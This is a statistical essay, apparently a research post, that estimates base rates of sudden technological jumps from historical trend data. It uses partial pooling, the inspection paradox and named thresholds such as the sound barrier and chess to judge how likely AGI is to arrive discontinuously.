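An average of waiting times leaves out the other 38 technologies. The table that Sempere posted in *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the 2021 exchange about AGI, includes ceramics, calendars, film, hearing aids and roller coasters, and he thought that probably none of these had jumped. A technology that never jumped has no waiting time to average, but its history still counts towards a hazard, which is the number of jumps divided by the exposure in which they could have happened. Two centuries of roller coasters without a jump, for example, add two centuries of exposure.

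The average wait is also a poor guide to the hazard even for the technologies that did jump. Suppose we follow many technologies for 200 years each, and the true hazard is 0.13% a year. Most don't jump in that time, and the average wait among those that do is about 96 years. If the hazard is thirteen times lower, at 0.01% a year, far fewer jump, but their average wait is still about 100 years. When jumps are rare, they are spread almost evenly across the period of observation, so the average wait is about half the length of that period whatever the hazard. Sempere's figure of 88 years therefore mostly reflects the length of time since 1750.

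To put the missing exposure back, one has to guess how long each of the 38 went without a big jump. About half of them, such as candles, paper and telescopes, were in use before 1750, so they get about 270 years each up to the survey in 2020. Film, chromatography and nanotechnology get much less. An average of 200 years seems reasonable. Then:

exposure = 969 + (38 × 200) = 8,569 years

hazard = 11 ÷ 8,569 ≈ 0.13% a year

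For a ten-year stage this gives 1.3%, about an eighth of the uncorrected figure. It would be 2.3% if the 38 averaged 100 years, and 1.0% if they averaged 250. Over 200 years, the corrected hazard implies that 23% of technologies would have a big jump, so it passes the test that the uncorrected one failed.

This calculation assumes that the hazard has been constant since 1750, that Sempere judged the 38 correctly, and that each technology could jump from the first year of its count. The eleven waits give no strong reason to doubt the first assumption. Five fall in the first half of the span from 0 to 163 years and six in the second, which is about what a low, constant hazard would produce. But eleven cases are too few to rule out a good deal of variation, and Sempere wondered whether there might be a minimum wait after a technology's invention, or a different rate in the inventor's generation.

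Sempere offered a 1% chance of a jump each year only for technologies that jump at some time. To get an overall rate for large robust discontinuities, he multiplied the 1% by the roughly 10% of technologies that he thought would ever have one, which gives 0.1% a year. That is the right order of magnitude. But a forecaster who applies the 1% to every technology will overestimate the chance of a big jump by a factor of about eight, and of a large robust one by more. Nobody knows in advance whether a technology belongs to the group that jumps, and each year without a jump makes it a little less likely that it does.

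Pooling many technologies matters for the same reason. For a single field with no jump in 70 years, Sevilla and Erdil's rule gives a 12.5% chance of a jump in the next ten years. They warn that the rule's estimates are too high when events are likely to take a long time and the record is short, because it in effect adds one imaginary event. With 11 jumps in 8,569 pooled years, the imaginary event has little effect, and the rule gives 1.4%.

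Another advantage of a yearly hazard over the formula with f is that it requires only the length of the stage, not the fraction of the whole history that the stage takes up. Most of these technologies are still developing, so the "lifetime" in a lifetime probability is the time up to the date of the survey. For AI, nobody can say what fraction of the whole history a coming decade will be.

### When the stage is a level

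So far we have treated a stage as a stretch of exposure, such as ten years or ten records. But a critical stage is often a level of capability, such as the point where AI matches humans, whenever that happens. This is the most serious complication for the low figures above, because large jumps cover more levels than small steps.

Suppose a metric climbs from 0 to 100 over 91 years, gaining one unit in each of 90 years and jumping ten units in the other. A year picked at random has a 1 in 91 chance, or 1.1%, of being the year of the jump. But a level picked at random, such as 63.5, has a 10% chance of being crossed by the jump, because the jump covered ten of the hundred units. In general, the chance that a jump carries a technology across a randomly placed level equals the share of all progress that came in jumps.

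Statisticians call this effect the inspection paradox and usually illustrate it with buses. If the gaps between buses alternate between 5 and 25 minutes, half of the gaps are long. But a passenger who arrives at a random moment does so during a long gap five times out of six, because the long gaps take up 25 of every 30 minutes.

For explosives, the two ways of asking give very different answers. The atomic bomb's jump takes up about one year in a thousand, but it covers every level of explosive power from twice to about 4,500 times that of TNT. If each doubling counts equally, that is 85% of the whole climb, which began at about half of TNT's power. Someone in 1900 who picked a dramatic level of explosive power and asked whether the world would reach it gradually would very probably have picked one that the bomb skipped.

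In the trends AI Impacts studied, large robust discontinuities accounted for an average of 14% of total progress, or 16% if progress is counted in percentage terms. Among trends with at least one such jump, the average was 38%. So for trends like these, the chance that a large robust discontinuity crosses a randomly chosen level of progress is about 15%, compared with 1% for a random ten-year period.

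Scaling these shares by 8%/32%, as before, to allow for the selection of the trends gives about 4%. Alternatively, if 8% to 10% of technologies have a large robust discontinuity, and it accounts for 38% of progress in those technologies, the overall share is 3% to 4%. Both calculations assume that the jumps in ordinary technologies are as large as the ones that AI Impacts collected. They are probably smaller, so 4% may still be too high. Nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from Sempere's big discontinuities. If it were also 38%, the chance of a big jump crossing a random level would be about 9%, but his category includes smaller jumps, so the true figure is probably lower.

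The argument also works when the critical level is fixed rather than random, as human-level ability was fixed by evolution, provided that the jumps fall without regard to the level. Mathematicians have studied this with random processes that can only rise, through steady drift and sudden jumps. Such a process "creeps" over a level if it passes through it smoothly. *Asymptotic behaviour of first passage time distributions for subordinators* (2013) restates a classical result by Harry Kesten that creeping is possible only if the process has some steady drift. As the level gets farther from the starting point, the chance of creeping approaches the drift's share of average progress. The chance of crossing by a jump therefore approaches the jumps' share, the same answer as for a random level.

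Real technologies never drift perfectly smoothly, since every record is a small step, so applying the result requires treating ordinary steps as drift and only large ones as jumps. The average share also no longer applies if critical levels tend to fall where jumps happen, or where they don't. The obvious example is a level that people chose afterward because something dramatic happened there.

The choice of scale also matters. AI Impacts' averages are nearly the same whether progress is counted in plain units or in percentages, but the results for a single metric can differ much more. In plain units, the atomic bomb accounts for over 99.9% of all progress in explosive power up to 1945, compared with 85% when each doubling counts equally. To use the share of progress for AI, a forecaster needs a scale that measures the distance between levels of general ability, and no agreed scale exists.

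### A jump in the period, or a jump across the level

"There will be a jump around the time AI reaches human level" could mean that a jump occurs during that period, or that a jump carries AI past human level. Suppose human level is 80 on some scale. A jump from 60 to 75 might happen during that period, but the technology would still cross 80 in small steps afterwards. A jump from 70 to 95 crosses 80 and skips the levels just below it, where people might have been able to study nearly human systems.

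A yearly hazard is right for a decade fixed by the calendar, such as the 2030s, but too low for a decade defined by what the technology achieves in it. Multiplying the yearly hazard by ten therefore underestimates the chance of a jump in "the ten years around the arrival of AGI", because those years are picked out by the level they contain. In the example with 91 years, a random year has a 1.1% chance of containing the jump, but the year in which the metric passes 63.5 has a 10% chance.

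The importance of a jump across a level can also depend on how far past the level it lands. *The time at which a Lévy process creeps* (2011) uses the standard term overshoot for this distance. If the level is equally likely to lie anywhere within a jump, the average overshoot is half the jump. In the example with the ten-unit jump, the overshoot is at least five units only if the level lies in the lower half of the jump's range, so the probability falls from 10% for any overshoot to 5% for one that large.

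Often a critical stage is a band of levels, perhaps from AI that can do most office work to AI that outperforms every expert. A jump touches the band if it starts inside it, or if it starts below and reaches it. For a jump of size J, a band of width w and a scale of total length L, the chance is about (J + w)/L. Averaged over technologies, this becomes:

share of progress in jumps + (jumps per technology × the band's share of the scale)

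AI Impacts found 0.37 large robust discontinuities per trend, so a quarter of that, about 0.09, is a fair guess for ordinary technologies. If the band covers a tenth of the scale, the estimate is 4% + 0.9%, or about 5%. The match with Shah's 5% is a coincidence. The 4% comes from the size of the jumps, so widening or narrowing the band changes the estimate only a little.

A government deciding how many inspectors to hire for the 2030s needs the probability of a jump in that period, so the low figures apply. The share of progress is a better guide to whether AI will pass human level suddenly, the question that started the argument about AGI. For that question, about 4% is a reasonable starting point for a large robust discontinuity. The table lists the main estimates and the additional assumptions behind each. All of them already assume either that the hazard is constant or that where jumps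 fall doesn't depend on the level.

| Event | Kind of jump | Main assumptions | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in a stage with a tenth of all exposure | Big | Lifetime probability of 24% | 2.7% |
| Jump in a stage with 19% of all exposure | Big | Lifetime probability of 24% | 5% |
| Jump in ten years, from Sempere's waits alone | Big | Every technology jumps sooner or later | 11% (too high) |
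| Jump in ten years, with the other technologies included | Big | The 38 others averaged 200 years without a big jump | 1.3% |
| Jump in ten years, from AI Impacts' yearly average | Large and robust | Every year counts equally | 1%, or 0.25% after scaling for selection |
| Jump in ten new records, from AI Impacts' average per data point | Large and robust | Every record counts equally, however often records come | 13%, or 3.4% after scaling |
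| Jump across a given level | Large and robust | Jumps in ordinary technologies are as large as those in the selected trends | 14–16%, or about 4% after scaling |
| Jump that touches a band covering a tenth of the scale | Large and robust | As in the row above, with 0.09 jumps per technology | About 5% after scaling |

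## Should the reference class contain only critical moments, or every stage?

The estimates so far treat the arrival of AGI like any other stage in a technology's history. Many people would call that a mistake, because AGI would be a turning point, and famous turning points such as the first atomic bomb seem to have involved jumps far more often than ordinary stages did. A forecaster who looked only at famous turning points might start with a 30% chance of a large robust discontinuity, instead of the 4% that comes from picking a level of progress at random.

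Shah took the opposite view in the 2021 debate about AGI. He pointed out that nobody would expect anything special to happen the first time a bridge was longer than ten metres, and he did not see why human-level AI should be different. He accepted that reaching human level would matter a great deal for the economy, but a level can be important to people without a jump being any more likely there.

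### Turning points chosen in hindsight

The trouble with famous turning points is that people choose them afterwards, and often because something jumped. Suppose that every technology goes through ten stages, and that each stage has an independent 3% chance of containing a jump. Historians then pick one critical stage for each technology. If a stage contained a jump, they pick that one. If none did, they pick whichever stage seems most important for other reasons. The chance that a technology has at least one jump is:

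1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

So 26% of the critical stages contain a jump, even though every stage had the same 3% chance beforehand. Someone who estimated the risk from the critical stages alone would put it at almost nine times its true value.

The bias is smaller if jumps influence historians' choices less. If historians choose a stage for its jump only half the time, and otherwise ignore jumps, about 15% of critical stages contain one, which is still five times too high. If they write only about technologies that jumped, and always choose a stage with a jump, the share is 100%. Dividing the same technologies into more stages makes the bias worse. With twenty stages, each has a risk of only 1.5%, but 26% of the critical stages still contain a jump.

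AI Impacts' 32%, which came from technologies with a reputation for abruptness, probably includes a milder version of this bias.

If the reference class contains every stage, nobody has to decide which stages were critical. The forecaster also has more data. Fifty technologies with ten stages each supply 500 stages, but only 50 critical moments if each technology has one.

### Thresholds that people named in advance

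Human-level AI is less subject to this bias. Researchers were already working towards it in 1956, which Davidson took as the start of serious work on AGI, so nobody singled it out because a jump had happened there. The fair comparison is with other thresholds that people named before anyone crossed them.

Breaking the sound barrier is a good example of a critical moment, because pilots and engineers had talked about the barrier for years before Chuck Yeager flew through it in 1947. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* lists no jump of more than ten years' progress near that date.

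Yeager's flight is missing from that series, which contains only official records, apparently for aircraft that can take off under their own power. A bomber had carried his plane into the air. Including his flight would make little difference. He reached about 700 miles per hour when the official record was about 650, and the record had been rising by an average of 16 miles per hour a year, so his lead equaled only about three years of average progress.

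The only jump in the series, of 19 years, came in 1956, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set the first official record above 1,000 miles per hour. Anyone who had chosen that round number as the threshold, instead of the speed of sound, would have seen a moderate jump.

Orbit is harder to judge. Sputnik, the first satellite, was launched in October 1957, but Wenz (2018), in *Nazis And Dead Dogs*, points out that rockets had already reached space in the 1940s. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) does not include Sputnik among its six jumps. The only jump it lists for 1957, one of 35 years, was made by pellets that were 864,000 kilometres away a day after launch.

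However, altitude is a poor measure of progress towards orbit, which mainly takes speed. Sputnik's launcher was a version of the Soviet R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7 about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could cross the Atlantic. So the same kind of rocket, in the same year, was a very large jump on one metric and no jump on another.

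The size of the jump when people first reached space depends on the choice of trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) puts Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight 23 years ahead of the trend in rocket-plane records. Extrapolating from only the last two records before his, both set by the X-15, would put him five years ahead, because the X-15 was improving faster than earlier rocket planes. AI Impacts preferred the longer trend, partly because one of the X-15 records was only two weeks old when Gagarin flew.

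In 1968, Apollo 8 took people to the Moon, about 276 times as far from Earth as anyone had been before. Yet it was only five years ahead of an exponential trend through the previous three records, which had roughly doubled every year. If the trend includes Gagarin's flight, growth is slower and the jump becomes 19 years.

For solar power, the threshold was grid parity, the point where solar electricity costs no more than grid electricity. The price of panels had been falling fairly steadily for decades. Sunny places with expensive electricity reached parity years before cloudy places with cheap electricity, so there was no single date when a jump could have happened. Chess is a closer comparison to AGI. People had wanted to build a machine that could beat the best players long before anyone could. Programs on ordinary computers overtook those players in the 2000s, and AI Impacts found a 2007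 jump of only a little over five years in the ratings of such programs.

| Threshold | Measure of progress | Jump at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Non-stop flight across the Atlantic, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Flight faster than sound, 1947 | Official airspeed record | Under 10 years |
| Missile that can cross an ocean, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
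| Satellite in orbit, 1957 | Altitude of any man-made object | Under 10 years |
| Person in space, 1961 | Altitude reached by a person | 23 years, or 5 |
| People at the Moon, 1968 | Altitude reached by a person | 5 years, or 19 |
| Ordinary computer that beats the best chess players, 2000s | Ratings of chess programs | About 5 years |

Two of the seven are large jumps, and both involve crossing an ocean. A plane that can fly only nine-tenths of the way across the Atlantic is no use for crossing it, whereas one that flies at nine-tenths of the speed of sound is already fast.

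Human-level AI could turn out to be like either. AI Impacts considered an argument that it would be like the ocean. On this argument, an AI slightly worse than people might be worth little, because employers would choose the people, and one slightly better might be worth a great deal. But people vary widely in skill, and the gap between a person and a machine varies from task to task, so AI would overtake different people at different tasks at different times. That would spread out the change in value. This reply seems right for most work, but it is less convincing for work that people can't leave to a machine until it can do all of it.

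AI Impacts also had an economic reason to doubt that thresholds produce jumps in value for money. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets reached 500 metres per second, and current guns reached only 100, manufacturers would be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to make the faster gun. Buyers would then get a much better gun at a much higher price, so bullet speed might jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts presented this argument as theory, with nuclear weapons as the main supporting example.

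Seven thresholds are too few to estimate a rate, and most were easy to find because people remember them. People tend to forget a threshold that somebody named and engineers then crossed quietly, so using only thresholds named in advance does not entirely remove hindsight. A better sample would come from old documents, such as lists of engineering prizes or published forecasts, and would trace what happened to every item in them.

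The earlier correction for how AI Impacts chose its trends reduces two jumps in seven thresholds to about half a jump in seven, or 7%. This estimate is rough, but it is close to the 4% for a random level.

### Early stages and mature ones

A stronger argument against treating all stages alike relies on differences that a forecaster can see beforehand. The most obvious is the technology's age. Early versions of a technology usually leave out many easy improvements, so one good idea can make it much better. Airliners, by contrast, have been improved for a century, and each new model is only a little better than the last.

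Sempere recorded whether each plausible jump in his survey came at the beginning of the technology:

| Size of the plausible jump | Technologies | At the beginning | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 | 3 | 9 |
| Medium | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Small | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| All | 32 | 5 | 27 |

The three big jumps at the beginning were nuclear weapons, spaceflight and PCR, and the two small ones were the bicycle and multitrack recording. Most jumps came later, but the later stages also make up most of a technology's history. If we count the beginning as one stage in ten, 3 of the 50 technologies, or 6%, had a big jump in that stage. Another 9, or 18%, had one in the remaining nine stages, or about 2% per stage. By this estimate, a big jump is about three times as likely at the beginning as in the average later stage.

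Three cases are not much evidence. The 95% confidence interval around the 6% runs from about 1% to 17%, which includes the 2%. If jumps were equally likely in all ten stages, at least 3 of 12 jumps would come at the beginning about 11% of the time.

The count also depends on where each technology's history begins. Sempere marked aviation "No", even though its big jump was the Wright brothers' plane. His entry for aviation goes back more than two thousand years and includes the balloons of 1783, so the Wrights come late in it. In a history of powered aeroplanes they would come at the beginning, and the count would rise to 4 of 12. Nuclear weapons come at the beginning of nuclear history but late in the history of explosives, so counting them as explosives would reduce the count to 2 of 12.

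Being early may also matter more than being first. When AI Impacts (2019) treated the land speed record as several separate trends, the first two jumps, of 12 and 13 years, came from early jet-propelled vehicles but not from the first one. Sempere's column would not show this pattern, because it covers only the beginning.

The AI Impacts survey cannot settle whether young technologies are more likely to jump, because it leaves out the first two points in each series, where their extra jumps would appear. It does show that old technologies can jump. People had been building ships for thousands of years before the SS *Great Eastern* produced a jump in ship size, and guns for centuries before the Paris Gun produced one in range.

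Economists and management researchers explain this with a cyclical model, which Park and Magee trace to William Abernathy and James Utterback in 1978 and to Philip Anderson and Michael Tushman in 1990, among others. In this model, a new approach upsets an industry, one dominant design eventually emerges, and years of small improvements follow until another new approach restarts the cycle. If the model is right, a technology can go through an early stage more than once, and the time since its last change of approach is a better guide to the chance of a jump than its age.

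Those researchers may not have meant jumps in the sense used here. Rice and colleagues (1998), cited by Park and Magee, defined a discontinuous innovation as one that might improve performance by a factor of five to ten or cut costs by 30% to 50%. A fivefold gain equals about 54 years of progress in a field that improves by 3% a year, but less than five years in one that doubles its performance every two years. An innovation can therefore transform an industry and still be too small to count as a discontinuity, so the cyclical model supports a higher risk after a change of approach but doesn't show how much higher.

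### Metrics that start from zero

Zero-to-one jumps are also a problem at the beginning of a technology, and AI Impacts leaves them out of its low base rate. For example, the first roller coaster increased the number of roller coasters from zero to one, but we learn little about technology from that.

But the first roller coaster also raised the most joy any roller coaster had caused from zero to some positive amount, and we can't infer from the exclusion how large that amount was. AI Impacts uses this example to introduce an argument it calls "starting high", which is that a new technology might score well on an important metric from the start. The first plane could not fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build narrower planes first. A more important metric than width might also start high.

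AI Impacts lists several reasons why this might apply to AGI. AGI would be an unusually new kind of thing, so it might begin progress on metrics that had never moved before. A fully developed AGI would be far more capable than anything that exists now, which suggests that even the most basic version might be impressive. A half-finished version might not be useful, just as half a word processor is not much good for writing.

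AI Impacts replies that an important metric is hardly ever entirely new. If AGI suddenly had an ability that could transform the economy, it would also produce a jump in broader metrics that people had long tracked, such as how well they can turn resources into profit. Usually somebody has already made progress towards the same goal by other means. Humans are also evidence against the idea that a basic AGI must be far superior to us, since we have general intelligence and did not immediately become much smarter.

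A jump can look much smaller on a broader metric. The balloon flight of 1803 went far higher than any earlier man-made object, but it reached 7,280 metres, only 8% higher than people are known to have climbed centuries before. In 1999, searchers found the mummies of three children whom Incas had sacrificed around 1500 on a South American summit 6,739 metres high. AI Impacts did not calculate a jump for the combined record, because nobody knows how high the Incas had climbed before that, but it could hardly be as large as the jump for man-made objects alone.

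The Wright brothers' plane also fits the reply. Its longest flight on its first day in 1903 was 852 feet. Two years earlier, an airship had flown about seven miles on a trip around the Eiffel Tower, so the plane did not increase how far people could fly under power.

The first transatlantic telegraph cable, by contrast, was a jump on a broad metric as well as a narrow one. No messages had been sent by cable under the ocean before, but the time it took to get a short message across had been falling for centuries as ships improved, and the cable jumped far ahead of that trend. AI Impacts was right that an important high start will show up on a broader metric. But it also thought that high starts on interesting metrics were unlikely, and its later research found this one. Nuclear weapons are another example, at least in explosive power per unit of weight.

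So a forecaster doesn't need a separate allowance for starting high, as long as the base rate comes from broad metrics. AI Impacts' count already includes the telegraph because it affected an old metric. The exclusion removes only jumps that didn't affect anything people had previously tried to achieve. AI Impacts says it may have overlooked some very broad metrics that unusual technologies affected, so the count may be slightly low.

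### The Wright flyer or AlexNet?

Even if young technologies jump more often, this raises the estimate for AGI only if AGI would be a young technology when it arrived. Participants in the 2021 debate disagreed about whether it would be. Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, described the disagreement with an analogy to the Wright brothers' plane.

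Yudkowsky's side treats AGI itself as the equivalent of the Wright flyer. The plane did not need a predecessor that flew almost as well, and an AI might begin to think generally in the same way. Christiano's side gives that role to AlexNet, a neural network that beat its rivals by a wide margin in a 2012 image recognition contest. On this view, AI since then has been going through something like the long, laborious improvement that turned the first planes into a useful way to travel.

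The question is whether AGI begins a new curve or is a late point on an existing one. One way to check is to look for AI systems just below human level. If many systems can do most of what people do, and each generation does more, human level is a point on their curve. But if the first AGI uses a method that draws little from those systems, it begins a new curve. This is possible under the cyclical model, since an old field can change its approach. Nobody can rule out such a change beforehand, and the systems on the old curve would look much the same whether or not one was coming.

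For a forecaster who has only base rates, the choice of reference class matters less than the heated debate about it suggests. On Sempere's figures, the first stage of a technology has about a 6% chance of a big jump and a later stage about 2%. A forecaster who thinks AGI is equally likely to be at the start of a new curve or late on an old one should average the two, which gives 4%. A forecaster who is certain that AGI is at the start of a new curve should still estimate only 6%.

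Yudkowsky's side did not base its argument on how often young technologies jump. Rob Bensinger, also of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that base rates for all technologies stop being relevant once you know you are building something like a new human mind. He said that when you are standing in a bookshop, you don't estimate your chance of finding a book from how few shops sell them. He also denied that the first version of a technology must be weak. Its power depends on how the technology works, and the first nuclear weapons could destroy cities.

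Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy found this hard to accept. If he gave a jump of the kind that Bensinger and Yudkowsky described more than a 5% chance, he did not see how he could avoid giving more than 5% to countless startups' claims that they are about to transform their industries. Those claims also depend on facts about physics or engineering that an outsider doesn't know, and many sound plausible.

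Karnofsky's objection is a good reason to keep some weight on base rates, even for a technology that seems unique. Bensinger's bookshop example is convincing because we already know what bookshops contain. Nobody had comparable knowledge of how an AGI would first appear, and an argument that AGI is different can replace the base rate only if it provides that knowledge.

### Combining the two rates

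A forecaster can use both the critical moments and the full set of stages. Statisticians often estimate the rate in a small group by combining the group's own record with the rate in the larger population, a method called partial pooling. Suppose that all stages together average 0.03 jumps per stage, and that ten critical stages, all named in advance, contained two jumps. The critical stages alone suggest a rate of 0.2, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.56.

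To combine the two, treat the overall rate as though it were an extra sample of critical stages. If that sample has 33 stages, then at 0.03 jumps per stage it contains about one jump:

(0.03 × 33 + 2) ÷ (33 + 10) ≈ 0.07

The estimate of 0.07 lies between 0.03 and 0.2, but much closer to 0.03, because the overall rate counts for 33 stages and the critical stages for only ten. With 100 critical stages and 20 jumps, the same weight of 33 would give 0.16, because the critical stages would count for more. The 95% range for the 0.07 estimate is about 0.015 to 0.16.

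The weight of 33 is a choice, and it should depend on how much the true rate differs between kinds of stage. If early, late and critical stages all had almost the same rate, the overall rate would be a very good guide to any of them and should get a heavy weight. If their rates differed widely, it would be a poor guide. Under the usual mathematical model for an unknown probability, the beta distribution, the weight is:

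weight = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

Here m is the overall rate and s is the standard deviation of the true rates, a measure of how far the different kinds of stage typically lie from the average. With an overall rate of 3% and two jumps in ten critical stages, the results are:

| Typical difference from the overall rate (s) | Weight of the overall rate, in stages | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 290 | 3.6% |
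| 2 percentage points | 72 | 5.1% |
| 2.9 percentage points | 33 | 7.0% |
| 6 percentage points | 7 | 13% |

Ideally, we would estimate s from data on many kinds of stage, after allowing for differences due to chance. Sempere's survey provides only weak evidence. Its rates of 6% for the beginning and 2% for later stages are each two points from their midpoint, which would suggest a weight of about 70. Chance could explain much of that gap, so the right weight might be higher. Someone with good reason to think critical stages are very different could use a lower weight, but should have that reason before looking at how many of those stages jumped.

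Partial pooling does not correct for choosing the critical stages in hindsight. In the earlier example, where historians labeled whichever stage had jumped "critical", ten critical stages would contain 2.6 jumps on average even though every stage had the same 3% risk. Two jumps in ten would therefore be no reason to estimate a risk above 3%. When stages were selected this way, a forecaster has to correct for the selection before pooling or leave them out.

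The thresholds in the earlier table allow a rough calculation with real cases. For large robust discontinuities, the overall chance that a jump crosses a given level is about 4%. A weight of 25 again makes the overall rate worth one jump. After the correction for how AI Impacts chose its trends, the seven thresholds add about half a jump:

(0.04 × 25 + 0.5) ÷ (25 + 7) ≈ 0.047

Counting both ocean crossings in full gives about 9%. That is a generous upper estimate for a threshold named in advance, but it is well below the 30% we would get from a list of famous turning points.

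## Do a technology's own earlier jumps make another more likely?

A forecaster might reasonably give a technology that has jumped before a higher chance of jumping again than one that has improved smoothly for seventy years. The size of the difference depends on how much jump rates vary between technologies. If all technologies jump at about the same rate, an earlier jump was mostly luck and barely helps predict the next one. But if a few jump often and the rest never do, a single jump is strong evidence that the technology is one of those few.

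The pooling formula for critical stages also works here, with years instead of stages. Technologies in general had a hazard of about 0.13% a year for big jumps, after the correction for technologies that never jumped. If that general rate gets a weight of W years, the estimated hazard for one technology is:

(0.0013 × W + its own jumps) ÷ (W + its own years)

AI is about 70 years old. With a W of 770 years, the general rate counts as one jump, and AI's estimated hazard is 0.12% a year if it has never jumped and 0.24% if it has jumped once. With a W of 77 years, which would be suitable if technologies differed much more, the estimates are 0.07% and 0.75%. So one past jump doubles the estimate with the longer W and multiplies it by eleven with the shorter one. Having no past jumps changes the estimate less, because at the general rate 91% of technologies would go 70 years without a big jump.

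If the forecaster counts the general record as W years of evidence, a technology's own record outweighs it when that record is longer than W years. AI's own record is 70 years long, so it outweighs the general record only if W is below 70. Choosing W therefore requires some evidence of how much technologies differ.

### Do jumps cluster in the same trends?

If some technologies are much more prone to jumps than others, jumps should pile up in a few trends and leave many trends with none. The 38 trends that AI Impacts studied allow a simple test. Suppose that jumps arrive independently and that every trend is equally exposed to them. The expected number of trends with no jump is then:

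38 × e^(−jumps ÷ 38)

For the 14 large robust discontinuities, this gives 26.3 trends with none, and so 11.7 with at least one. The actual number was 12. The same calculation for each of the four kinds of jump gives:

| Kind of jump | Jumps | Trends with at least one: found | Expected | Trends with two or more: found | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 | 34.2 | 14 | 25.6 |
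| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 | 24.4 | 10 | 10.4 |
| More than 10 years and robust | 20 | 16 | 15.6 | 4 | 3.7 |
| At least 100 years and robust | 14 | 12 | 11.7 | 2 | 2.0 |

The 88 jumps cluster strongly in some trends. If jumps were independent, about four trends would have none, but eighteen had none, and the chance of a gap that wide is far below one in a million. The clustering disappears when only robust jumps are counted, and both robust rows match what independence predicts almost exactly.

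This suggests that much of the clustering comes from badly fitted trends. If an analyst fits a straight line or an exponential to growth that is actually faster, one new record after another will land above the fitted trend. British warship tonnage supplied 11 of the 88 jumps for this reason, and all 11 disappear if one fits a hyperbola. A very slow average rate has a similar effect. In 1876, Rouen Cathedral added less than four metres to the height of the tallest freestanding structure then standing, but this counts as a jump of about 300 years because the average rate since prehistory was so low.

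The method can also count a single speed-up as two jumps. When progress speeds up, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend only after two discontinuities in a row, so it still measures the second fast record against the old, slow rate. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser was a jump of thousands of years, and the Meidum pyramid, built about 40 years later, was another of more than a thousand. Most people would call that a single change in how Egyptians built. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump, though these counts come from a quick look at the graphs.

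The same event can also count as a jump in more than one trend. AI Impacts tracked structure height in four ways, and the Eiffel Tower is a jump on three of those measures. Each measure has between five and eight jumps, so structure height accounts for at least 20 of the 88. Some trends had more chances to show a jump than others. The image recognition series had three yearly readings, only one of which could count as a jump, while some other series had dozens.

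Some of the clustering is probably real. Three of the four jumps in superconducting temperature came in 1986 and 1987, after the discovery that a new family of ceramics could superconduct quickly led to others. These jumps represented 26, 140 and 10 years of progress. A forecaster who has just seen a jump of that kind should expect more fast progress soon, but it has little bearing on whether the field will jump again forty years later.

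### How much can the test rule out?

The match for large robust discontinuities is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests on only 14 jumps. Suppose half of the 38 trends could never have had such a jump, and all 14 fell at random among the other 19. They would still land in 12 or more different trends about 12% of the time. So the test doesn't rule out quite large differences between technologies.

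It is even weaker evidence about technologies outside the sample, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. If some technologies never jump, the search would have left most of them out, and those in the sample could look alike even though technologies in general differ.

The discontinuities may also cluster by area, which the table does not show. Both trends with two large robust discontinuities measured the speed of crossing the Atlantic, one for messages and one for military payloads. Four of the ten events behind the large robust discontinuities were Atlantic crossings: the two telegraph cables, the 1919 flight and the first intercontinental missile. If the three Atlantic speed measures count as one area, the chance that any area would have four of the ten events is about 4%. That is suggestive, but the grouping was chosen after seeing the results.

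The Atlantic measures have a plausible reason to jump repeatedly, because each faster technology affects them suddenly, once it can cross the whole ocean. So a past jump is better evidence of another when the forecaster can identify what caused it and see that the cause still operates.

### The doubled rate in trends that had jumped

Data from AI Impacts seem to show directly that past jumps predict future ones. Its trends averaged 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year, while those with at least one averaged 0.002. The rate per data point was 1.4% across all trends and 4.9% in those with at least one.

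Neither comparison is evidence of clustering, because a trend's first jump both puts it in the higher group and raises that group's average. Similarly, if 38 people each roll a fair die twice, those who roll at least one six will average more sixes than the whole group. If 14 jumps were spread at random over 38 identical trends of equal length, the trends with at least one would average about 1.2 jumps each, compared with 0.37 overall, so selection alone would produce a roughly threefold difference.

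It is fairer to leave out the jump that qualified each trend and count how many of the 12 trends had another. Two did, or 17%, which is the same share we would expect if jumps arrived independently.

### If only some technologies are prone to jumps

Sempere's survey suggests a sharper division between technologies than the counts of trends do. He offered his yearly rate of about 1% only for technologies that jump at some time, which implies two types of technology. For example, 24% of technologies might be jump-prone, with a hazard of 1/88 a year for big jumps, while the other 76% never jump.

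Take 100 technologies, 24 of them prone. A prone technology has a chance of e^(−70/88), or 45%, of getting through 70 years without a jump. So after 70 years about 11 of the 24 have still not jumped, along with all 76 of the others. Someone looking at one of these 87 technologies should give it a 12.5% chance of being prone. If it is prone, its chance of a jump in the next decade is 1 − e^(−10/88), or 10.7%. The overall chance is therefore:

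0.125 × 0.107 ≈ 1.3%

In this model, only prone technologies jump, so a technology with one confirmed jump must be prone. Its chance of another jump in the next decade is the full 10.7%, about eight times as high.

| What the forecaster knows about the technology | Chance that it is prone | Chance of a big jump in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its history | 24% | 2.6% |
| No jump in 70 years | 12.5% | 1.3% |
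| One confirmed jump | 100% | 10.7% |

How one old event is classified can therefore affect the estimate more than seven decades of smooth progress. When it is unclear whether the event was a real jump, the forecaster should average the last two rows, weighted by the probability of each case. If there is a one in five chance that AI has already had a real jump, the estimated chance of a jump in the next decade is 0.2 × 10.7% + 0.8 × 1.3%, or about 3.2%. With even odds, it is 6%.

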